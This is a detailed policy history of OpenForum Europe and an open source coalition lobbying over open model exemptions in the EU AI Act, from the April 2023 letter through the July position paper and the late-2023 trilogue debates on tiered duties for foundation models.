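# OpenForum Europe and the 2023 open source coalition on foundation models in the EU AI Act

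## OpenForum Europe and the AI Act before April 2023

OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a non-profit think tank in Brussels that works on open source software, open technical standards and European Union digital policy. In April 2023, OFE and seven other organisations sent a letter to members of the European Parliament negotiating the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The letter was about AI models that developers publish for anyone to use and modify. That July, all the signatories except OFE and Wikimedia published a longer and better-known position paper. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with lighter duties for some openly licensed models.

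### The think tank and its money

Graham Taylor, Basil Cousins and Robert Blatchford founded OpenForum Europe (OFE) in 2002. According to its *About OFE*, the organisation originally aimed to spread open source software among businesses, consumers and governments, and later expanded its work to include standards, public procurement, cybersecurity and cloud computing.

OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a small organisation. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL* (2024), which reproduces OFE's entry in the EU's lobbying register, gives a total budget of €370,573 for 2021, from EU funding and a source listed only as "other". Two Commission grants account for €66,100 of that, and the entry does not break down the rest. Eleven people worked on policy, nine of them full-time. The entry lists seven topics that OFE followed in 2022, with the AI Act last.

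Part of OFE's support comes from industry. OpenForum Europe's *Supporters and partners* mentions open source foundations, small European firms and "global industry players". Supporters are distinct from members, who are all individuals according to the register. FOSS Patents (2010), a blog hostile to OFE, described IBM, Google, Oracle and Red Hat as its members and accused it of pursuing their commercial interests in the name of openness. That account is partisan, but OFE did have corporate ties. OpenForum Europe's *OFE Standardisation SIG* (2008), the charter of a working group on standards, lists Oracle, IBM and Sun among the founding members.

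GitHub, the code-sharing company, also signed the April letter and sponsored OFE's 2023 summit. It is unclear whether GitHub or any other signatory was also a standing, paying supporter, or in which years. Among the supporters OFE announced around that time, Sony Europe and the software firm Nextcloud joined in 2022, Linux Foundation Europe later that year, and Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation in February 2024 (Nummelin Carlberg, 2024, *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*). None of these five signed the letter. Being called a supporter is also weak evidence of payment, since OpenForum Europe's *Support OFE* explains that some organisations give money while others contribute ideas, expertise or joint projects.

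Much of OFE's work involves bringing other groups together. It once hosted a policy meeting with the Free Software Foundation Europe and, by its own account, signed an open letter with other free software groups, a similar form of action to the 2023 letter. OpenForum Europe's *Year in Review 2024* (2025) describes a shared mailing list and fortnightly online meetings that it uses to help open source organisations coordinate their work on EU laws. When OFE joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that promotes open technology, the alliance's chief executive praised its "unique convening role in Europe". The mailing list and meetings support that description, although praise is to be expected in a welcome message.

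### The other seven signatories

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the largest platform for storing and sharing code. The company Hugging Face runs a similar site for AI models and organised the more than 900 researchers who worked on BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. EleutherAI is a research collective that has built open versions of large language models since 2020. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes very large collections of captioned images for training AI. Creative Commons writes the standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work. Open Future is a European non-profit that develops policy for "digital commons", resources that people share and govern in the public interest. Wikimedia is the movement behind Wikipedia.

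### Weights, licences and the making of an EU law

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer who publishes the weights lets others run the model on their own machines, examine it, or train it further on new data (fine-tuning). An open licence gives others legal permission to use, study, change and pass on the work. An open repository is a public site, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where people post code and weights for others to download.

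GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper, describes six layers of software in a working AI system. The model is only one of them, and its weights do nothing until somebody adds the software that runs it and an interface to the outside world. This mattered legally because the Act regulated AI "systems". If a model alone was not a system, a researcher who uploaded one had arguably supplied nothing that the law covered.

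The European Commission drafts EU laws. Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each adopt a position on the draft. Within Parliament, committees with a stake in the subject send opinions to the committees in charge. Negotiators for the three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Under EU product law, duties normally begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, meaning that it supplies the product commercially or for its first use. Much of the argument over open models was about whether posting one in a repository counts as either.

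### How open models came into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal applied its main duties to high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. Those duties did not cover a general-purpose model until somebody used it for one of the listed purposes. Open Future noted that this was true whether or not the model was developed in the open.

The Council's 2022 drafts changed this by adding "general purpose AI" (GPAI), meaning systems that perform broadly useful functions such as recognising images or answering questions. The definition applied however a provider supplied the system, "including as open source software". Developers would have had to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

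Alex Engler, a researcher at the Washington think tank Brookings, set off the debate with *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). Engler argued that the rules on open models were largely unnecessary, because the Act would apply anyway once somebody used a model in a covered application. He also argued that they would do harm. Few institutions can afford to train such models, and if legal risk deterred the non-profit projects, large technology companies would be left without competitors and outside researchers would lose models they could inspect. The Council's draft did contain two exemptions that might have helped. One covered models used only for research, but open source developers mostly want people to use what they build. The other required developers to ban and prevent misuse, but nobody can prevent misuse once the weights are public.

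The weakest part of the case is the prediction about lawsuits. Engler imagined that after a disaster, a company might sue the volunteers whose model it had built on, but gave no example of such a suit. The article discloses that Google donates to Brookings, though its argument goes against the interests of the large firms at least as much as it serves them.

By contrast, a broad coalition of civil society groups wanted the Act to cover GPAI and impose meaningful obligations, to ensure protection against high-risk uses. Open Future acknowledged this concern and warned that a careless exemption could become a loophole for malicious actors. The Council's December 2022 position kept GPAI in scope but exempted small and medium-sized companies and providers that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses. It had no exception for open source as such.

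By contrast, Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in its opinion of 12 September 2022 to exempt open source AI until someone put it into service or supplied it for payment. Whoever did so would then have carried most of the compliance burden, but the original developer would still have had to help with some of the information.

### What GitHub and others wanted

In *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 5 October 2022, Creative Commons opposed any duties on the creators of general-purpose AI. As a fallback, it proposed rules that would not constrain open source tools and would focus on cooperation between creators and users with an ongoing relationship.

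GitHub published its own paper on 20 October, with five requests:

1. State in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems, and expect cooperation with system providers only from commercial suppliers of software and models.
2. Make clear that code-sharing platforms are not "distributors" of AI systems.
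3. Extend the Act's exemption for research and development to the sharing of open source code and models.
4. Delete the Council's clause that applied GPAI duties to a pre-trained model even when its user would go on to fine-tune it.
5. Recognise the role of open source, using an amended version of the legal affairs committee's exemption, and strike the reference to open source software from the Council's definition of GPAI.

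The second request protected GitHub's own business as well as its users. The fifth was more moderate than it looks, because GitHub added wording to the committee's exemption so that an open system put into service for a high-risk purpose would fall under the Act even if nobody paid for it. The paper said the exemption should not encourage companies to open-source a system just to escape regulation. In return, GitHub wanted the original developers freed from any duty to assist the firms that built on their work.

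The future allies disagreed on that last point. Creative Commons would have preferred no GPAI rules, and GitHub would have preferred an exemption that lasted until deployment. Open Future favoured a Mozilla Foundation suggestion to exempt non-commercial open releases if the developers publish the information that later users need in order to comply. The later signatories still had no joint text by the end of 2022, although they shared a complaint.

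### OFE and GitHub

OFE had worked with GitHub long before the AI Act. In October 2018 they and the software company Red Hat held an event in Brussels on the EU's copyright reform, described in GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018). The dispute was over a rule likely to make websites filter what users upload. The Council wanted to exempt only non-profit open source platforms, but GitHub, a business that hosts freely licensed code, wanted "not-for-profit" removed. The difficulty of separating open source from commerce arose again with AI. In December 2021 OFE and GitHub ran a panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (GitHub, 2021).

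Their closest documented contact over the AI Act itself came on 3 February 2023, at the EU Open Source Policy Summit, which OFE holds each year just before FOSDEM, a large developers' conference in Brussels. OpenForum Europe's programme, *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023*, lists GitHub and the Eclipse Foundation, an open source body, as gold sponsors. In its description of a panel on the unintended effects of lawmaking, OFE named the AI Act among the laws that had "created unintended regulatory risk" for open source, along with the Copyright Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, a then-pending law on the security of digital products.

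GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, gave his first speech on public policy that day. The text, GitHub's *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, is blunter than the October paper: "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act". Dohmke argued that most of them are volunteers, students or academics with no compliance department, so the burden should fall on "entities shipping products". His main example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that researchers in Munich had released the previous August. Training it had cost more than €500,000, and open source developers soon got it to run on a phone.

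The same idea evidently came up at the summit. In *Summary from the EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023*, Linaker (2023) noted as one takeaway that requirements should fall on companies selling products built on open source, not on the people who maintain the code for free. So OFE hosted the exemption argument ten weeks before the April letter, at an event GitHub helped to fund. This is good evidence of a working alliance, but much weaker evidence that OFE shaped the argument, which Engler and GitHub had published the year before. OFE was also focused largely on other legislation. In *OFE Year in Review*, Nummelin Carlberg (2023) named the Cyber Resilience Act and a new directive on product liability as the highlights of its year.

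### The €65–95 billion figure

OFE's clearest contribution to the case was an estimate, published in a 2021 study, that open source software adds between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's gross domestic product. OFE had announced that it had won a Commission contract to study the economic impact of open source software and hardware with Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute.

The estimate is for 2018 and rests on a statistical comparison of code contributions with economic output across EU countries. Such comparisons have trouble separating cause from effect, because richer economies also employ more programmers. The range is also wide, with the top almost 50% higher than the bottom. The estimate covers open source software in general and gives no value for openly released AI models, or for the part of that value that the AI Act might have put at risk.

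Advocates and lawmakers still repeated the estimate. OFE's Paula Grzegorzewska presented it at the 2021 panel with GitHub. The legal affairs committee included it in the recital that justified its draft exemption, crediting "research by the European Commission", and GitHub reproduced that recital in its October paper. GitHub's *The changing nature of governmental policies around open source* (2022) cited the range again in November. At the summit, Dohmke used only the upper end, "up to 95 billion", compared it with the combined output of the air and water transport industries, and credited "the OpenForum Europe study". Lawmakers therefore saw the same estimate credited to both the Commission and a think tank that campaigns for open source. Recital 102 of the final Act still refers to "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy" from open source but omits the figure.

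## The April 2023 letter that OpenForum Europe signed

By March 2023, Parliament's negotiators had an open source exemption in their working text. They were also preparing rules for general-purpose AI and presented their proposal on 14 March, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). A draft dated 23 March combined the two, exempting open source AI but not general-purpose models.

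OFE and the seven other organisations objected in a letter dated 14 April, according to Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023). They emailed it to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the rapporteurs steering the bill through Parliament, and to two other members, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss. The signatories wanted a change before 26 April, when the committees in charge expected to vote.

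It is unclear who drafted the letter. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub worked with "a coalition of open culture and AI development organizations" to send it. The full text, in Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, describes the work of EleutherAI, LAION and Hugging Face at some length. OFE appears only as a signatory, although the letter uses the €65–95 billion estimate from OFE's economic study.

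The letter was poorly timed. On 13 April, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reported on a group pressing for the opposite. On 17 April, 12 members of Parliament published their own call for new rules on powerful general-purpose AI (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023).

### The draft exemption of 23 March

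In a footnote, the signatories reproduced the draft, which exempted "free and open source AI components", meaning openly licensed software, models and data. The Act would apply to a component only if a provider placed it on the market or put it into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned system, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot or deepfake generator.

Posting a component in an open repository would not count as placing it on the market. Developers would not have to help a company that built a high-risk system on their work. The draft merely encouraged them to publish model cards and data cards, which are short, standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

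The draft also listed signs of commercial activity: charging for the component, except in dealings between very small firms; charging for technical support; using personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility; and offering a platform "through which the provider monetises other services". The last sign could plausibly have applied to Hugging Face when it released its own models, but the signatories did not object to it.

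They sorted what the Act would still cover into three categories:

1. all commercially deployed open source AI systems;
2. open source systems put into service that were high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties;
3. all open source general-purpose AI systems.

The signatories called much of this "well-reasoned" and asked Parliament to delete only the sentence that created the third category. Under that sentence, the exemption "should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models" as described in Article 28b, which covers the duties of those models' providers.

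### What the deletion would have changed

A non-commercial developer of open models like EleutherAI, which posts its weights for free, would fairly clearly have had no duties under the Act if the sentence were removed, but risked having to meet all of Article 28b if it stayed.

The Act would still have covered high-risk uses, whether or not anybody paid for them. A firm that built a hiring tool on an open model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the model's original developer would not have had to help the firm.

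The signatories meant commercial models to stay covered, and Open Future summarized the request that way. But their first category is broader than the draft they quoted. Under the draft, an open component that was sold stayed exempt unless it was also part of a high-risk system, a banned system or one with transparency duties. A company selling a chatbot built on an open model would have been covered because chatbots had transparency duties, but one selling the same model to sort warehouse records could have argued that the Act did not apply. To get what they described, the signatories needed an extra sentence about commercial models as well as the deletion.

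### Would Pythia have needed 2,464 registrations?

The letter's main example was Pythia, a set of language models that EleutherAI had just released for research into how such models learn. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They trained each size twice, once on a large public collection of English text and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed.

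They also saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Checkpoints let researchers see when a behaviour appears. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, the larger models started to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data. The smaller models mostly did not show this pattern.

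Article 28b would have required providers to register their models in an EU database. The signatories counted every checkpoint as a separate model, so they multiplied 16 models by 154 checkpoints each to get 2,464, and warned of "nearly 2500 registrations".

The letter does not quote Article 28b as it stood in March. The closest comparison is the text Parliament adopted in June, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), which gives the count little support. It required a provider to "register that foundation model". "Foundation model" was Parliament's new term for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. An annex listed the contents of an entry, including a name or reference identifying the model, its data sources, its capabilities and risks, the computing power used and the test results. The annex does not mention checkpoints, and the provider had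 to keep the entry up to date, which suggests one entry that changes over time.

EleutherAI also organizes the checkpoints as parts of one model. According to its model card, *Pythia-70M*, they are branches of a single repository, and the last is identical to the version on the main branch. The 16 copies saved at step 0 would not have met Parliament's definition, which required training "on broad data at scale", because they had not been trained.

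Sixteen registrations is therefore a more natural reading than 2,464. The text could still be read to require the higher number, since it had no rule for grouping versions and anyone can download a late checkpoint and adapt it. It could also be read to require none, since the duties applied before a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, and EleutherAI describes Pythia as a research suite "not intended for deployment".

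The example did show that the drafters had finished products in mind and that their rules were a poor fit for experimental releases. Even 16 registrations would have been a real burden for a non-profit, because Article 28b also required testing, documentation and quality management.

### The case for exempting open models

The signatories argued that open models let academics, regulators and the public look for bias, security flaws and environmental costs without relying on the company that built the model. In one experiment on Pythia, an open model suite, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from saved checkpoints, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Outsiders could not run that experiment on a closed model.

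They could not run it with the final weights alone either, because it needed the training data, code and checkpoints, all of which EleutherAI had published. The draft exemption depended on the licence and did not require developers to publish any of these, so a company could have released its weights, kept its data secret and still qualified.

The other main argument was about competition. The signatories wrote that open development had "disrupted the narrative" that only large companies in two countries would build AI, and offered Europe another path. They named several successful open projects but gave no evidence of how much these had weakened the large companies' position.

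In a July master's thesis, *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schranz (2023) found that supporters and opponents of regulating open source AI both appealed to security, transparency, progress and dependence on large non-European companies. Schranz also criticised the opponents of regulation for portraying open source developers and Big Tech as separate camps. The letter's signatories included GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary.

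### The case against

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, opposed a "blanket exemption", even in Parliament's narrower version, which did not cover foundation models. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean pointed out that "open source AI" had no agreed definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, had only begun work on one for AI that June. Without a definition, companies could claim the label to avoid the rules.

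Muller and Rebrean's second objection was that the exemption could make exempt components less attractive to firms in Europe that build on them, defeating its economic purpose. If a developer publishes an unrepresentative dataset under the exemption and a company uses it in a high-risk system, the company must show that its data meet the Act's standards. That may be very difficult for data it did not collect. The objection is strong because the March draft also freed the original developer from having to help.

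The signatories left room for some exemptions. They wanted a strict definition, a review of which duties open source developers could reasonably meet, and a way for authorities to intervene if a component became too risky. Calling Parliament's exemption "blanket" was somewhat unfair, because the text still covered components supplied as part of banned or high-risk systems.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, raised a different objection, about misuse, in its 2026 submission to the EU, *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Once a developer releases weights, copies spread and nobody can recall them. Users can also easily remove a model's safeguards, and the think tank notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models altered in this way. It still recognises large benefits from open models and proposes that developers provide stronger evidence of safety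 before releasing more capable ones.

This applies much more strongly to the models of 2026 than to Pythia, which was small and had no safety training to remove. But the deletion the signatories asked for would have covered any future open model released non-commercially, whatever its size or capability.

The signatories replied that general-purpose AI did deserve "careful regulatory scrutiny" and that commercial and high-risk uses would remain covered. That coverage addresses most of the harm that identifiable companies might cause, apart from the gap for low-risk commercial models. It does little about someone who downloads the weights to commit fraud, since that person is unlikely to register a system or follow the Act's requirements.

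Open Future, one of the signatories, soon accepted part of the objection. In its *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), published on 2 May, Zuzanna Warso wrote that foundation models carry risks that "cannot be fully addressed at the application level", and that developers had to deal with them during research and development. That position is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which the signatories had asked Parliament 18 days earlier to leave non-commercial developers out of the Act.

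### LAION's separate letter

Warso was responding to another letter, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which LAION had published after news in late April that Parliament's groups had reached a deal. Its backers included ELLIS (a European network of AI researchers), the German AI Association (which represents more than 400 companies) and 27 individuals, most of them academics. OFE did not back it, and LAION was the only signatory of the April letter that did.

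LAION asked that the Act make compliance reasonably possible for open source research and development, with exemptions "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed models offered as a service. It also wanted duties to match a model's actual risk, so that small or specialised models would not face the same rules as the most powerful ones. Finally, it asked the EU to build public supercomputing facilities where researchers could study large open models and test the riskiest systems under strict security.

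LAION asked for less exemption and more public money than the April signatories did. It accepted that some rules would apply to open foundation models, and argued about how heavy they should be. It also put more emphasis on sovereignty, warning that Europe could end up dependent on a few foreign firms. LAION proposed no wording, whereas the April signatories identified the exact sentence to delete.

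### What Parliament adopted in June

Members postponed the committees' 26 April vote to reconsider the text in light of systems such as ChatGPT, Agence Europe reported. The committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, as announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

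The adopted recitals were favourable to open source. Recital 12a repeated the economic estimate and the general exemption for open components. Recital 12b kept the rule that posting these components in an open repository does not count as placing them on the market. Under Recital 12c, their developers should not have to meet duties towards companies further along the supply chain.

But the sentence the signatories wanted removed remained, with only its terminology changed. Article 2(5e) now ended: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." Article 28b also stated that its duties applied to models provided under open source licences. In one respect, developers were worse off than under the March draft, in which Article 28 had freed them from having to assist companies that built high-risk systems on their work. The adopted article had no such sentence. Only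 recital 12c addressed the point, and recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

Stability AI, which develops open image models, drew the same contrast in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* between the helpful recitals and the binding text, which excluded models from the exemption. In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller doubted that the exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing by themselves, since most working systems either contain a foundation model or interact with people.

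Keller also noticed that a non-commercial developer could argue that the duties in Article 28b never applied to it. Providers had to meet those duties before making a model available on the market or putting it into service, and recital 12b stated that posting in an open repository was neither. The opposite reading was at least as plausible, because Article 28b expressly included open source models. Keller thought such models should have lighter duties rather than none, and hoped the trilogue would settle the question.

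## The July 2023 position paper and the trilogue

On 26 July 2023, six weeks after Parliament's vote, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They wrote it for the trilogue negotiators and proposed changes to Parliament's text, which had the most detailed rules on models.

### The five requests

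The coalition asked the negotiators to:

1. Define "AI component". Parliament's open source exemption depended on the term but did not explain it.
2. Make clear that developers do not come under the Act by building open source components together or posting them in public repositories. This was also meant to free them from Article 28, under which suppliers had to help companies that built high-risk systems.
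3. Keep the AI Office, a new EU body that Parliament had proposed to coordinate enforcement, and have it work with open source developers.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the Act's research exemption.
5. Set proportional requirements for foundation models that take account of different uses and ways of developing them, including open source.

To support its second request, the coalition cited the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, which the EU was still negotiating. Drafts of both exempted open source software supplied outside a commercial transaction and put the duties on the manufacturer that built it into a product. The paper also repeated OFE's €65–95 billion estimate and linked to the Commission's announcement of the study.

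The fourth request was mainly about demos, web pages where anyone can try a model. The coalition argued that demos let people with few technical resources look for faults, and that Parliament's ban on real-world testing under the research exemption would impede these demos. It accepted that Parliament was trying to close a loophole, but proposed no limit on how many people could use a demo or for how long, so a company could have called a popular chatbot a demo.

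### What Article 28b required

The fifth request took up most of the coalition's attention. The coalition wanted to split the duties in Article 28b, as Parliament had adopted it, into a baseline and an upper tier:

| Paragraph | Duty of the provider | Tier proposed in July |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law; document the risks that remain | Baseline |
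| 2(b) | Use only datasets with suitable governance, including checks on sources and bias | Baseline |
| 2(c) | Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, with extensive testing | Upper |
| 2(d) | Reduce energy and resource use; make it possible to measure and log consumption | Upper |
| 2(e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Baseline |
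| 2(f) | Set up a quality management system | Upper |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database | Upper |
| 3 | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | Upper |
| 4 | For generative AI: meet the Act's transparency duties, build safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Baseline |

The coalition called quality management the biggest obstacle. A quality management system normally depends on having a finished product, which determines what standard is good enough, and staff who know both the law and the technology. Volunteer projects usually have neither. The coalition did not mention that Parliament had softened the duty by giving providers "the possibility to experiment in fulfilling this requirement". But the phrase is vague, and a small group could not have known in advance what a regulator would accept.

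The coalition's objection to independent auditors was weaker. It warned that paragraph 2(a) could be read to require expensive outside specialists, but the adopted text referred to "independent experts", not auditors, and only as an example of an appropriate method. The coalition also noted that outsiders can already examine open models freely, which a developer could have cited to argue that it met the requirement.

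On energy reporting, the coalition pointed out that open projects often train on computers that somebody else runs, and only the operator can measure consumption accurately. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, later proposed that a provider that could not get the energy figures should disclose who operated the hardware and where. Together with the amount of hardware and the training time, that would be enough for a reasonable estimate. This would have solved the reporting problem without exempting anyone, although paragraph 2(d) also required providers to design models to use less energy.

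The coalition's last objection was that a loose group of volunteers may have no person or organisation to take responsibility for the records for ten years, even though a public repository would store the files anyway. EleutherAI, for example, had worked for almost three years before it became a legal entity.

The coalition raised no specific objection to paragraph 2(c) or to registration, though it moved both to the upper tier. The paper described Pythia's 154 checkpoints per model as "models in themselves" but dropped the April warning about nearly 2,500 registrations.

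### Problems with the two tiers

Under the proposal, the baseline would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. The other duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that passed a threshold that the AI Office would set and periodically review.

The baseline kept paragraph 2(a), including the reference to outside experts that the coalition had just criticised, and the coalition suggested no new wording. If the paragraph did require paid auditors, volunteers would still have had to pay them. The coalition also accepted all of paragraph 4, including state-of-the-art safeguards against illegal output. These could be expensive for a small group to build, and users of an open model can remove them.

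The paper also defined the upper tier in two ways. It first described models that "are commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold". Its more detailed wording covered models made available on the market, or "put into service and exceed a certain threshold". If a non-profit posted the weights of a very powerful model for free and did not run it as a service, the first definition would include the model because of its power, but the second arguably would not, because nobody had sold it or put it into service. Open Future's announcement of the paper gave a third definition, based only on commercial use.

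The same non-profit might even have been exempt from the baseline. In its second request, the coalition asked that posting components in a repository not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service, and the paper treated models as components. Read literally, the two requests together would have left a group that only posted weights with no duties under Article 28b. Keller had noticed the same gap in Parliament's text in June, and the July paper did not fix it.

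This was probably a drafting error. Open Future wrote that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption for open source foundation models". Creative Commons also rejected a full exemption in its own announcement and acknowledged that open source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people.

### The change since April

In April, all six organisations had wanted non-commercial developers exempted from Article 28b, but in July they accepted that some of its duties were "justified" and offered to have the baseline apply to everyone. Creative Commons had changed its position even more, since in October 2022 it had opposed any duties on the creators of general-purpose AI. The new position was close to the lighter duties that Open Future had argued for by June.

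OFE and Wikimedia signed the April letter but not the July paper, and neither appears to have given a reason in public. GitHub wrote that the April group had included "our policy paper co-authors", which implies that others had also signed the letter. It did not name them or explain why they were missing from the July paper. It is unknown whether OFE disagreed with the new position, was not invited, or had some other reason.

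OFE's main legislative work that year was still on the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. According to its *Year in Review 2023* (2023), OFE hosted weekly calls on the two laws, where open source groups helped shape a common position. The review does not list the AI Act among OFE's achievements and mentions AI only as one of the debates ahead in 2024. These priorities do not explain OFE's missing signature, since signing a finished paper takes little time.

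OFE does not appear to have published a statement on the AI Act during the trilogue either. It held an event in Madrid in 2023 on EU laws that affected open source, as part of a series in countries holding the Council presidency. It is unclear whether the AI Act came up.

### Tiers enter the negotiations

GitHub promoted the coalition's case in the press. Its chief legal officer, McKinley (2023), had already asked for open source developers to have a say in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*. After the paper came out, GitHub's Peter Cihon told Tech Brew, in *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, that a "controversial" provision required "full control of the development chain". The phrase was the coalition's description of what the duties in Article 28b would amount to in practice, and the article itself contained no such requirement.

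The paper soon won support from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which wanted firm rules and had joined a group of experts that spring in calling for safeguards on general-purpose AI. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a Mozilla Foundation letter to Parliament's negotiators dated 10 August, Maximilian Gahntz cited the July paper and asked for "proportionate obligations" on open source developers. But Gahntz also insisted that the original developers of foundation models keep some duties, because some risks can be dealt with only during initial development.

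At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a two-tier approach. All foundation models would be subject to good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would have further duties such as outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) noted that this resembled the July paper.

Spain, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, then circulated a plan with three tiers. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes them:

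1. All foundation models would have transparency duties, including documentation of the model and its training, internal attempts to make it misbehave (red-teaming), and benchmark tests.
2. "Very capable" models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them, would also face red-teaming by approved outsiders.
3. Widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or consumer users, would have additional duties.

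Spain's first tier was similar to the coalition's baseline, but its upper tiers depended on computation and reach, whereas the coalition had put every commercially deployed model in its upper tier. A small company selling access to a modest model would have had heavier duties under the coalition's plan than under Spain's.

### Competing proposals for open models

Creative Commons welcomed Spain's approach the day before the trilogue of 24 October. *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), which it wrote with Communia, an association that defends the public domain, asked for lighter burdens on small firms, non-commercial developers and models built with open source software. The statement supported more transparency about training data, but not a duty to list every item.

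OFE did not sign that statement either. Copyright Society's copy lists the signatories as Creative Commons, its Italian chapter, Communia and the Polish organisation Centrum Cyfrowe. Wikimedia's role is less clear, because it is not on that list but Infojustice's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) names Wikimedia Europe as a collaborator.

The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies and entrepreneurs, went further in favour of open models. In a statement with three AI firms, including Germany's Aleph Alpha, it proposed requiring documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no other obligations. Closed models would need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

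This plan rewarded openness directly, whoever the developer was. A large company could have avoided the heavier duties by publishing a very powerful model. The coalition's threshold was meant to prevent that avoidance. The Forum would also have let developers withhold information to protect intellectual property and business secrets, so a model could have counted as open even with important parts missing.

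The Forum rejected Spain's computing threshold, arguing that the amount of computation does not correlate with capability or risk. Computation is an imperfect guide to risk, but more of it does generally produce more capable models. The Forum also wrote that the measure generally relates to CPUs rather than GPUs, though GPUs in fact do most of the computation in training large models.

Larger industry groups wanted less regulation overall. In October, DigitalEurope (2023), the main trade association for digital companies, called open source exemptions "essential for innovation". Google (2023) proposed leaving the choice of models, the methods for assessing risk and the measures against it to voluntary codes or similar forums.

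### France, Germany and Italy object

After the October trilogue, a deal on tiered rules seemed close. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and Spain presented a draft on 5 November.

France and Germany then opposed the tiered approach, preferring to regulate uses of AI rather than models. Mangin also reported, in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, that Spain had proposed abolishing the exemptions for open source models. Negotiators were therefore considering both the structure the coalition preferred and a proposal that could have hurt its members. The lighter the first tier's requirements, the less losing the exemptions would have hurt them.

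On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical information about their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. Engler had made a similar case for open source in 2022. Their proposal would also have benefited European companies with their own foundation models, and Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and the French firm Mistral.

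Open Future opposed the three governments, although the governments' plan would have spared open developers most of the duties the July paper had contested. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Keller and Warso argued that too little regulation would not help open source either. They wanted binding transparency and documentation duties for all foundation models, including data on resource consumption. That was stricter than the July paper, which had put energy logging in the upper tier because many open projects could not do it.

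They also wrote that Spain's compromise included "key elements" of the coalition's July approach. The two are similar, but Spain did not necessarily get the idea from the coalition. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, had separately proposed three layers of rules for foundation models, and several other groups favoured tiers.

DigitalEurope took the opposite side from Open Future. Its *Joint statement* (2023) of 23 November, made with national trade associations, backed the move to limit the rules to transparency and argued that nobody could measure which models were "high-impact".

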